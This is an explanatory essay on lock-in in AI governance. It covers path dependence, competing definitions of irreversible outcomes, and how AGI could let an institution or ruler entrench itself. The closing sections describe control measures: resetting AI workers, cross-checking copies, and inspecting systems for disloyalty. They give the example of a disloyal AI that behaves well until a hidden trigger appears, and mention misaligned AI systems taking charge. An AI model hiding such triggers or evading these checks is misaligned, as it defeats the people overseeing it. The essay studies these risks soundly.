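# Irreversible Outcomes in AI Governance: What Counts as Lock-in and Whether It Can Happen Gradually

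## What lock-in means and where the idea comes from

Lock-in is a condition in which an important feature of a society, such as who governs it or which values guide it, has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Writers differ on the exact criteria. Economists have used the word since the 1980s for markets that settled on one technology and stayed with it. Writers on the long-term future, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI), use it for whole civilisations.

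A law can do great harm without creating lock-in if people can still repeal it. Suppose a parliament passes a ruinous tax, and an opposition party campaigns against it, wins the next election and repeals it. Now suppose the parliament instead abolishes elections, gives the ruling party sole power to dismiss judges and generals, and makes it a crime to propose changing any of this. These changes may hurt fewer people in their first year than the tax would have, but opponents can no longer reverse them by winning an election or appealing to an independent court.

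Most real arrangements fall between these two. The European Union requires unanimity for some reforms, and amending the US Constitution takes more than one supermajority. The political scientist Pierson explains in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that designers build such barriers on purpose, partly to bind rivals they expect to hold office soon. The barriers slow repeal but still allow it.

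### Path dependence

Path dependence is the way earlier choices or accidents narrow what can happen later. It can make some outcomes harder to reach well before anything becomes unchangeable. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, history has an enduring influence where path dependence operates, and present conditions alone do not explain why things are as they are.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington took on manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs were appearing that had no typebars to jam, and some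 had a more sensible layout.

Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and typing schools taught it first on Remington's keyboard. Offices then bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout those offices had. Relearning a layout was hard for typists, but manufacturers could easily change a keyboard, so they adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the American industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

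How much harm this did is disputed. David relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a later layout, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined those experiments in 1990 and found them dubious. The ergonomic studies they preferred put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most. Puffert, reviewing the debate, cites another expert's estimate of about ten percent but accepts that switching would still cost more than it gained. So although the keyboard is decent evidence that accidents can persist, it is poor evidence that they do much harm when they do.

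In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) made the general argument that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it. In his model, each technology improves as more people adopt it. According to Arthur's page at the Santa Fe Institute, four leading journals turned down the original 1983 paper over six years.

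Pierson thinks politics is more prone to this than markets are. One of his examples, drawn from the political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan, is the European party system. At certain moments, deep conflicts divided a population, and organisers turned the divisions into parties. Founding a party is expensive, but an existing party has already met that expense, and voters who do not want to waste their ballots have a reason to stick with a party that others will also support. The parties carried on from one election to the next, and the party systems "froze".

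Political arrangements can also persist because people in office can rewrite the rules in their own favour, which has no counterpart in the keyboard story. This can turn a small advantage in power into a large one. Eventually, the stronger side may not need to use its power openly, because its opponents expect to lose and stop contesting the matter. The imbalance therefore becomes harder to see as it grows.

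Pierson illustrates the logic with a standard example from mathematics. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix of colours eventually settles, but nobody can predict in advance where it will settle. Early draws affect the result far more than late ones, though no single draw fixes it.

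Path dependence does not imply permanence, and Pierson says it is not credible that the social landscape could freeze for good. Change continues within limits, and those limits last only until something erodes or overwhelms the mechanisms that keep the path in place. Anyone who claims that a civilisation could become locked in is therefore claiming more than path dependence, and has to explain why those mechanisms would last for centuries or longer.

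### Three degrees of irreversibility

Some changes are merely expensive to reverse, so somebody can pay to undo them and may well decide to. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own track gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and moved quickly to a single standard once demand for traffic between regions grew. Spain still has its own gauge. Puffert reports an estimate that converting it would cost five billion dollars. That cost had kept the country from converting, even as closer ties with the rest of Europe made the mismatch more expensive.

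Practical irreversibility is a stronger condition, in which reversal is possible in principle but nobody has both the means and the motive to bring it about. Britain's small coal wagons, for example, were obsolete by the early twentieth century, and research that Puffert summarises found that modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But ownership of the wagons was scattered among collieries and others. Regulation obliged the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the fleet had been replaced, so no railway could profit by starting the change. After the Second World War, the state nationalised both the railways and the mines. It then bore the costs of the change and received the savings, and the small wagons went out of use.

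This is a reason to use the label carefully. Practical irreversibility depends on who has which means and motives at a given time, so a change of ownership or government can end it. Anyone who claims that a future order would be practically irreversible has to explain what would prevent a similar change.

Strict irreversibility means that no action available to anyone could restore the earlier state. Human extinction is a clear example. Another is the annihilation of a people, which Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes as a terminal loss for that people even though humanity goes on. Laws and public offices are rarely irreversible in this sense, because people with the power and the will can usually rebuild them from records. Most arguments about AI and lock-in therefore concern practical irreversibility. For example, a regime that commanded obedient AI systems could dissolve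 itself at any time, but it would not want to, and those who wanted it gone would lack the means to remove it.

Stopping a process is also different from restoring what it destroyed. A fishing ban can end fishing immediately, but the fish may take decades to return, or may never return. Similarly, a government could ban the use of AI in deciding welfare claims and then find that none of its staff remember how to decide them. A process can also become impossible to stop before it has destroyed much. Bostrom thought this might be true of a future race to colonise space, so the only feasible remedy might be to prevent it from starting.

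### From existential catastrophe to gradual loss

Much of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom's paper. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classed it as an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used advanced surveillance or mind control to make itself safe from revolt would be an existential risk, since it might hold humanity back for good.

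The same paper contains a slow route to disaster, which Bostrom called a whimper. An advanced civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things people value have all but disappeared. Gradual lock-in is thus about as old as the rest of the subject. (*Here Are The Pathways*, a 2026 post that grew out of the founding of Formation Research, a group working on lock-in risk, traces the concept of AI lock-in to Bostrom in 2005. The core of it was there three years earlier.)

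Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) used the term "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", as quoted in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which proposes a different test. By then several writers had begun to ask how such a state could come about. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, written shortly before William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in 2022, Karnofsky asked why emperors and dictators who wanted to keep things as they were forever had never managed it. Among the obstacles were that rulers died, new generations replaced the old, and no ruler could watch more than a little of what went on. Karnofsky argued that advanced technology could remove all of these obstacles, though rivalry between societies might survive and keep the world changing. He also called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty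 hand-wavy" and listed it among the weak points in his case.

*AGI and Lock-in* made the longer argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let people build institutions that faithfully pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The argument is about what would be feasible and mostly leaves open whether anyone would want to do it. It largely concerns institutions built deliberately to last, but it has a gradual variant. A ruling group might first secure its power for a few decades, use that time to extend its hold to a few centuries, and continue in this way, with no sharp point at which its values became fixed.

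In 2025 writers turned to processes that need no such builder. Kulveit and colleagues coined the term gradual disempowerment for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. MacAskill wrote of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that could easily have been different, that last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change its value. *Here Are The Pathways* adds a concentration of power that results purely from economic or political imbalance, without anyone overthrowing the existing order.

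Bostrom set his "whimper" in a technologically transformed future civilisation. The newer accounts start with companies automating jobs and executives becoming more involved in politics, both of which people can already observe. The permanent end state is still a forecast, and there is much less evidence for it than for the early steps. *Here Are The Pathways* calls its own taxonomy "somewhat arbitrary".

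### What could become locked in

Lock-in is not bad by definition. Many people would gladly make basic human rights, such as a ban on slavery, permanent, and both Karnofsky and *AGI and Lock-in* mention human rights as a candidate. Some stability may even be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent later. But the means of protecting a right against every future majority would protect a creed or a dynasty just as well. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making institutions stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is attractive, but a right is locked in only if voters cannot abolish it, which means that one generation has decided the matter for all the others.

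There are four candidates for lock-in. The first is an institution, such as a constitution or a ruling body, that persists and keeps to its purpose. The second is power, where the same group stays in charge whatever the institutions are called. The third is human agency, people's ability to influence their economy, culture and government, and the fear is that they could lose it permanently. The fourth is legitimacy, which can mean either a government's right to rule or people's belief that it has that right. Some of these can last while others change. A parliament may go on meeting under its old rules, and citizens may go on believing in it, long after a company or a machine has begun making the important decisions.

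An intentional seizure of power would at least give people an event to notice and resist. It is harder to tell whether a series of small changes, each of which people could have reversed without great hardship, can leave a society in a condition nobody can undo, without any triggering event. The urn suggests that this is possible in principle, since its mix of colours settles without a decisive draw. Unlike an urn, however, a society contains people who can notice the drift and change the rules, so much depends on whether they would still have the means to act by the time they noticed.

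## Competing definitions of a locked-in state

Writers on lock-in disagree about when it has happened. Five invented cases show where their definitions part ways:

- AI systems enforce a world constitution, and no person or body has any means of amending it.
- An ageless ruler of the whole world could dissolve the regime on any morning, but never will.
- The world economy swings between boom and slump for ever, and governments rise and fall with it.
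- After centuries of open debate, a society has settled on its values. Its members would still listen to a new argument, but they are very unlikely to meet one that changes their minds.
- One of two rival countries becomes the world's dominant power. Its leaders and laws go on changing, but the distant future differs from the one its rival's victory would have brought.

### Cannot change and will not change

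*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in. The result may be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Ord describes a locked-in outcome as "almost impossible to change". The wiki entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, uses a stricter definition, under which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

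The constitution clearly meets Ord's test, but the ruler is a harder case. If the ruler counts among the people who might make a change, change is easy and the regime is not locked in, but if only the subjects count, it is locked in. *AGI and Lock-in* rejects Ord's wording because anyone who applies it must first list the relevant agents and the options open to each. This is especially hard when some of the agents are AI systems built to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI that guards the constitution may be physically able to rewrite it. Whether the constitution is locked in then depends on whether the AI counts as an agent free to amend it or as part of the mechanism that prevents amendment.

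MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, similarly argues that defining lock-in as the impossibility of change excludes some of the central scenarios the term ought to cover. For example, powerful people might shape society in a certain way indefinitely because they never change their views, even though they could.

Ord's own examples include such scenarios. According to the EA Forum's page on dystopias, he divides unrecoverable dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. If nobody wants the dystopia, it presumably persists because people fail to act together. If some want it, the rulers could end it but choose not to, and the subjects who want to end it lack the power. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a regime of this kind, a totalitarian power that has enslaved the world and leaves humanity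 no way out. But if most people want the dystopia, "almost impossible to change" is an odd description, since they could start dismantling it whenever they wished.

Showing that nobody can amend a constitution requires different evidence from showing that a ruler never will. The first requires evidence about powers, such as who commands the army and who controls the machines that enforce the law. The second also requires predicting someone's preferences over centuries. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might cede power or reflect at length on what to do with it. He thinks reflection would be less likely than in an open society, because a dictator is under no pressure to defend a moral view and need never hear an opposing one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that a dictator might deliberately avoid moral learning so as not to be changed by it. These conjectures are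 reasonable but untested, since there has never been an ageless dictator.

The two claims can also be hard to tell apart. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might then choose a certainty that no evidence could shake. A zealot who was unwilling to change before the edit would arguably be unable to change after it. Either way, the outcome is practically irreversible unless somebody else steps in.

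The ruler's regime has the qualified kind of stability that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. It may be safe from revolt, invasion and decay but still vulnerable to the ruler changing their mind. Its security then depends on how likely that is, which people can debate without first settling who "could" do what.

### How likely a state is to last

*Beyond Existential Risk* defines civilisation as locked in when it reaches a state it will almost certainly never escape, or when it enters that state's basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the range of starting points from which a system drifts towards the same resting place, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Under this definition, the ruler's regime counts as locked in if the ruler will almost certainly never relent. Lock-in can also happen well before civilisation reaches the final state, because entering the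 basin is enough.

The paper's phrase "extremely unlikely to ever leave" sets a very demanding standard, and a government can look permanent to everyone alive yet fall far short of it. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. For a 90% chance of surviving a million years, the yearly risk would have to stay at roughly one in ten million.

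The limiting case is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a system can enter but has no chance of leaving. MacAskill suggests this model in a footnote to the collected essays that Forethought published. *AGI and Lock-in* uses the same idea to argue that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. This holds only if the chance does not fall towards zero, and a society that understood the danger might well make it fall.

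The time horizon in *Beyond Existential Risk* is "ever", while *Here Are The Pathways*, a post from Formation Research, uses "lock-in" for a feature of the world, typically a negative element of human culture, that becomes stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A dynasty that ruled for eight hundred years and then collapsed would qualify under this definition but under no other in this section. So would many things that worry nobody, such as the seven-day week, which has lasted for more than two thousand years. Only the word "typically" and a judgment about what counts as negative separate such cases from worrying ones. *Here Are The Pathways* concedes that its definition is "a bit vague", that MacAskill's term may be more precise, and that even a precise definition would be extremely hard to turn into something measurable.

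Every definition based on persistence must also specify how finely to describe society. A world that can never escape a boom-and-bust cycle is in one state for ever if the whole cycle counts as a state, but if "boom" and "slump" are separate states, no state lasts and nothing is locked in. MacAskill thinks a good definition should cover such cycles. But according to a footnote in the Forethought collection, coarse descriptions count too much as lock-in. A society might last for thousands of years in which people are free and wonderfully happy, science advances and bargaining has replaced war. Few would call it locked in, because so much inside it would keep changing, but under a coarse enough description it would be a single state that persists.

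### When uncertainty falls

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by the long-run outcome instead of the present state. It counts an important feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterward, with a much smaller set of possibilities having non-trivial probability.

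Under this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. Human extinction qualifies, but so does a future in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and can never again coordinate. Their societies may differ greatly, but the lack of a common government is permanent. The rise of a dominant country can also qualify, even if its constitution later changes radically, as long as its victory settles much of what eventually happens.

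The definition depends on a probability judgment, so it must specify whose judgment counts. A journalist who discovers a secret treaty will revise her forecasts, but her discovery does not make the world locked in. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore appeals to an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but who still treats things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. A real forecaster can then be unsure what this observer would think, and say, for example, that an institution has a 50% chance of being very stable. This separates the forecaster's ignorance from how open the future actually is. It also means that nobody can measure the relevant probabilities directly.

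Even with the probabilities in hand, the boundary stays vague. Suppose a civilisation could end up under one of three regimes, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25%. After some event, these become 90, 8 and 2%. One standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which multiplies each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and adds up the results:

- Before: 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.50 = 1.56 bits
- After: 0.14 + 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.54 bits

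The uncertainty would be 1.58 bits if the three regimes were equally likely and zero if one were certain, so the event has removed about two thirds of it. Whether this counts as lock-in depends on the threshold. It does if the threshold is 0.6 bits of remaining uncertainty, but not if it is 0.5. Counting the surviving regimes does not avoid this problem, because the count depends on what probability is considered "non-trivial". All three regimes survive the event if the cutoff is 1%, two survive if it is 5%, and only one survives if it is 10%.

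The answer also depends on how many regimes one lists. If the favoured regime is split into two versions, equally likely both before and after the event, entropy falls from 1.96 to 1.44 bits. That is a drop of 26%, compared with 65% under the earlier list, although the event is the same. Entropy does not measure how much the difference between the two versions matters. If it matters a great deal, much of what matters is still open, but if the versions differ only in the colour of the flag, the shorter list was better.

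MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but grants that it has no sharp threshold, because it doesn't specify what counts as "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. This matters most for slow change. If the fall from 1.56 to 0.54 bits were spread evenly over ten years, uncertainty would drop by about a tenth of a bit each year. An observer comparing one year with the next might never report a significant reduction, even though comparing the first year with the last would show that most of the uncertainty had gone.

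Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most concerned about a special case, global value lock-in. It occurs when powerful actors, who might previously have ended up adopting many different values, all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The condition counts as lock-in if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is, even if an encounter with aliens ends it after a billion years. An unamendable constitution does not guarantee global value lock-in, because powerful people might obey the same rules forever and still disagree about everything the rules leave open.

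Robin Hanson, an economist, objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that talk of value lock-in mixes up two different processes. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them. Or no one might be in charge, and competition in a stable environment might gradually favour whichever values are fittest. Either could satisfy the definition of global value lock-in, but they would have to be reversed in different ways. The ruling power could relent, whereas competitors who all regretted the result might still be unable to change unless their rivals did too. Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to restrain the competition could itself lock in everyone's values. People who try to prevent "value lock-in" without specifying which process they mean may therefore cause the other.

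The settled society illustrates a weakness that *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges in its own definition. The definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from a case where thoughtful people have reflected for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds, though they remain open to it, because uncertainty drops steeply in both.

The same ambiguity appears in a mathematical model of belief. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and treat a loss of diversity among people's beliefs as its visible sign. In their model, one AI adviser and a group of users estimate an unknown number. Users keep taking new measurements, which are noisy but right on average, and combine them with the AI's estimate. But the AI learned its estimate from the users, who treat it as independent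 evidence and so count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from these double-counted opinions, and the loop repeats.

Let N be the number of agents including the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group grows ever more confident in a false value. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are slightly above 0.1, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows.

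Confidence rises on both sides of that threshold, because people who are learning the truth also become surer of it. Growing certainty is therefore not enough to identify an error. Calling the false belief "irreversible" could also mislead, because under the model's equations, users who stopped trusting the AI would fall back on their measurements, which point to the right answer. They could abandon the false belief at any time, but they have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

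Qiu and colleagues also looked at real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the conceptual diversity of users' messages after new versions came out. In some cases diversity rose over time instead. The drops fit the proposed feedback loop, but they are not yet evidence that the narrowing is permanent.

### Whether the change matters

While drafting his essay, MacAskill found that the term "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion. He also thinks it can lead people to underestimate how much they could alter the future's course, as he explains in the Forethought footnotes. He keeps the term only as shorthand for large amounts of path-dependence. He relies instead on the concept of persistent path-dependence, which requires that an effect was avoidable, that it lasts, and that it predictably changes the value of the future.

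An event can count as persistent path-dependence even if it leaves the amount of uncertainty unchanged. If the three regimes in the earlier example are worth 100, 50 and 0 on some scale, and their probabilities are 40, 35 and 25%, the expected value is 57.5. If one country then defeats its rival and the probabilities become 25, 35 and 40%, the expected value drops to 42.5. Entropy is still 1.56 bits, because the first and third probabilities have only swapped. All three regimes remain possible, so *AGI and Lock-in*'s definition does not apply. But if the shift lasts, it is a clear case of persistent path-dependence, which is why MacAskill uses whether the United States or China becomes dominant as an example.

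Conversely, if all three regimes were equally valuable, uncertainty could fall from 1.56 to 0.54 bits without affecting the value of anything, and MacAskill's third condition would fail. His concept therefore requires a value judgment, while definitions based only on persistence or falling uncertainty do not. People who rate the regimes differently will disagree about whether an event mattered and whether it did harm.

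The effect need not be close to catastrophic. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which governments could form a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future is otherwise worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. This permanent loss is hardly an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense, but it is persistent and path-dependent, and in this example it is larger than the expected loss from the extinction risk.

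The settled society counts as locked in only if its debates could have ended differently. If every thoughtful civilisation would eventually reach the same conclusions, those conclusions did not depend on any particular historical event. *AGI and Lock-in*'s definition would not apply either, because the imaginary observer would have expected the result from the start.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely its possible values spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. This is his personal estimate, not the output of a model. On this view, lock-in is no longer an on-off condition, and the future could become one third more settled without anyone being able to say that it had become locked in.

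### Losing influence for good

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment directly in terms of whether people still have a say, which none of the definitions above does. It requires that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and permanently lacks realistic means of restoring it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still be in this condition. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. People need not supervise every machine to avoid disempowerment. The test is whether they can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

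The paper distinguishes present influence from the prospects of keeping or regaining it. It represents influence as a number from 0 to 1, and separately defines the probability that a given process will not end in permanent loss of influence. Suppose one society scores 0.2 for influence and has a 90% chance of avoiding permanent loss, while another scores 0.8 and has a 30% chance. People in the first society have little say today but will probably recover it, whereas people in the second still run most things but will probably lose control for good. An observer who measured only present influence would wrongly conclude that the first society was at greater risk of permanent loss.

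Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale has no calibration or threshold. They also acknowledge that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest, and that choosing which kinds of influence matter takes a normative judgment. Because the scale does not address distribution, the test does not settle the case of an ageless human ruler. One person has enormous influence and everyone else has none, and it is unclear whether "humanity" has lost its influence.

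### How the cases come out

The table gives a verdict for each case. It assumes that the state matters, that it lasts, and that history could have gone otherwise.

| Definition | Unamendable constitution | Ruler who never will | Endless boom and bust | Settled society | Newly dominant country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to change | Yes | Only if the ruler does not count as someone who could act | Yes, if nobody can end the cycle | No | Only if nobody can end its dominance |
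| Extremely unlikely ever to leave the state | Yes | Yes | Only if the whole cycle is one state | Yes | Only if its dominance never ends |
| Stable for centuries or longer | Yes | Yes | Only if the whole cycle is one feature | Yes, though not a typical harmful case | Only if its dominance lasts that long |
| Long-run uncertainty falls sharply | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the overall pattern | Yes | Only if the range of outcomes narrows enough |
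| Global value lock-in | Only if it also fixes powerful actors' values | Yes, if the ruler's values are fixed and nobody else has power | Not if values swing widely with the economy | Yes | Only if all powerful actors' values stay in a narrow range |
| Persistent path-dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent human disempowerment | Only if people lose their influence over the future | Unclear | Not by itself | No | Not by itself |

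Persistent path-dependence applies to all five cases, so it is the safest term for a writer who wants to leave nothing out. That breadth also makes it a poor warning, because it covers both the settled society and the ageless tyrant, and telling them apart requires a view about value. The test for human agency separates the settled society from futures in which people have no way back, but it misses the boom-and-bust world, where people may keep every formal and practical power except the power to stop the cycle.

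A gradual loss is easiest to describe with the definitions that concern a trajectory. Uncertainty can decline over decades, and a society can drift into a basin of attraction without any sudden, visible change. Ord's test can also gradually come to apply, as one option after another becomes too burdensome or dangerous to use. In each case the date of lock-in would be partly a matter of convention, like the day a child becomes an adult, but that would not mean nothing had changed.

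Evidence is the harder problem, because every definition here except Formation Research's depends on what happens over a future far longer than anyone can observe, and even that one needs centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that a loss is irreversible, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove permanence. If people lost control of an institution in 2040 and had not regained it by 2090, we could accurately say only that they had not regained it in fifty years. To call the loss permanent, we would also have to explain why every realistic way to regain control would remain unavailable.

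## How an institution could be made to last indefinitely

Governments that looked permanent have kept falling, so a claim that people could never regain control has to explain why that pattern would end. *AGI and Lock-in* starts with four reasons why they fell: foreign intervention, ageing and succession, new technology, and rebellion. The list may be incomplete, and its items overlap. The paper uses it to argue that AGI could remove these causes of instability. If it did, history would be a poor guide to the future.

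### What ended earlier regimes

A world government could last longer than past regimes because no foreign power could overthrow or unsettle it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years when Germany lost a war, and Spanish conquistadors and their native allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. Japan almost gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet appeared in 1853. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one, not that one will form.

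The evidence on ageing is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the write-up of a podcast episode, reports that he also put the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Sandberg, the episode's guest, disagreed. He had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to data on political leaders and used it to model a world in which authoritarian rulers did not age. Such models estimate how a factor such as age changes the risk of an event over time. Without ageing, the rulers' average time in power rose by four years, from about twelve. Sandberg explained that few dictators die at home in bed and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

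Regimes also tend to survive a leader's death. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators dying in office between 1946 and 2012, and the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of them. Kendall-Taylor writes in *When Dictators Die* that most changes of leader create openings for regime change, but death in office does not. This is compatible with Caplan's view of succession, because a regime can outlive its leader and still change direction, as when Khrushchev denounced Stalin while the same party remained in power.

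The four-year estimate is only partly reassuring, because it is an average. It would be the same if 98 of every 100 dictators gained nothing and the other two gained 200 years each. The estimate is also small because something other than old age usually removes dictators first. If loyal machines protected rulers from their associates, ageing would become one of the main remaining limits on their rule, and abolishing it could add far more than four years.

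New technology has often favoured new values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Changes of this kind would end at technological maturity, when society has invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one power were so far ahead that no invention could let a powerless faction overtake it.

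Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to beat a state whose supporters stay loyal. A government that automated its army and police with faithful AI systems would no longer depend on the loyalty of soldiers and police, and with a large enough advantage in power it would also be able to defeat any rebels. This answer to rebellion, like much of the rest of the argument, depends on the AI systems remaining faithful.

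### Preserving the aims

An institution needs a record of its founders' aims to keep pursuing them in the distant future. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing whole minds instead, which could be emulations of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start up a copy of a stored mind and ask it.

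Stored data can decay, but copying protects against this. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and technicians compare the copies at the end of the year and restore all of them to the majority version. The scheme breaks down only if most of the copies fail in the same year:

- With three copies, the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.
- With five copies, it is 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵, or about 0.001%.

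Five copies would not be enough for a million years, since a yearly risk of 0.001% implies about ten failures over that time. With eleven copies, the risk over the whole million years is only about 0.04%. Error-correcting codes can also protect data, with much less extra storage than plain copying. Running each part of a calculation several times and passing on the most common answer can protect calculations. The extra hardware this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so squaring the number of operations only doubles the extra hardware.

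This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. Suppose that one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that destroys all the copies. Then the majority has at least a 0.1% chance of failing each year, however many copies there are. That is a hundred times the risk for five independent copies, and over a thousand years it gives a 63% chance of losing everything.

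Storing the copies around the world protects them against fires and earthquakes, but not against a faulty update sent to all of them. Error correction guarantees only that a program runs as written. If the program is a mind that can be persuaded, an argument may change every copy's views in the same way without any data being corrupted.

### Keeping the systems faithful

The institution must therefore build AI systems that share its aims, and keep them from drifting as they learn. Researchers call the first task the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would need only human-level systems, and they would not have to be competitive because it could ban rival systems. It could also use slow and expensive methods to understand its own systems. It might be able to tolerate small errors too. For example,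 an AI that enforced a ban on weapons of mass destruction could misjudge borderline cases as long as it stopped the flagrant ones. If alignment failed altogether, ordinary human politics would probably not continue either, because misaligned AI systems might end up in charge.

Drift is a problem because an institution cannot keep its AI systems unchanged if they have to learn in order to act in the world. If their values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning may shift them. The institution's goal may also rest on concepts whose meaning changes. For example, an AI told to preserve democracy will need to decide what counts as a voter in a society that contains digital minds.

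The proposed safeguards reduce the power of AI systems that have learned a great deal. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI judge, brief each with the facts and arguments in a different order, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. It would often reset ordinary AI workers to a tested state. Some jobs need long experience, so a research AI might study a subject for months, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design.

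The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises, but testers cannot simulate every situation. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until somebody showed it the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but may be impossibly hard to find. The institution could closely supervise systems whenever something unprecedented appeared, or inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

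As a last resort, the institution could avoid ideas that threatened its stability by stopping research in philosophy, and perhaps technological progress too. Values that people would abandon on reflection might then last because nobody was allowed to reflect on them. This option strengthens the argument that an institution could last indefinitely, but it makes the resulting society much less attractive. A society that stopped inventing too early could fail to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Constantly resetting and testing the AI systems could also do them enormous harm if they have interests of their own.

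### Preventing disruption

Natural disasters would be a modest threat. Ord put the risk of a natural existential catastrophe at about one in 10,000 this century. If that rate stayed constant, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of going a million years without one, so the institution would have to be hardier than present-day humanity. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it probably would be. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and AI systems with nuclear power or large energy stores would not need crops.

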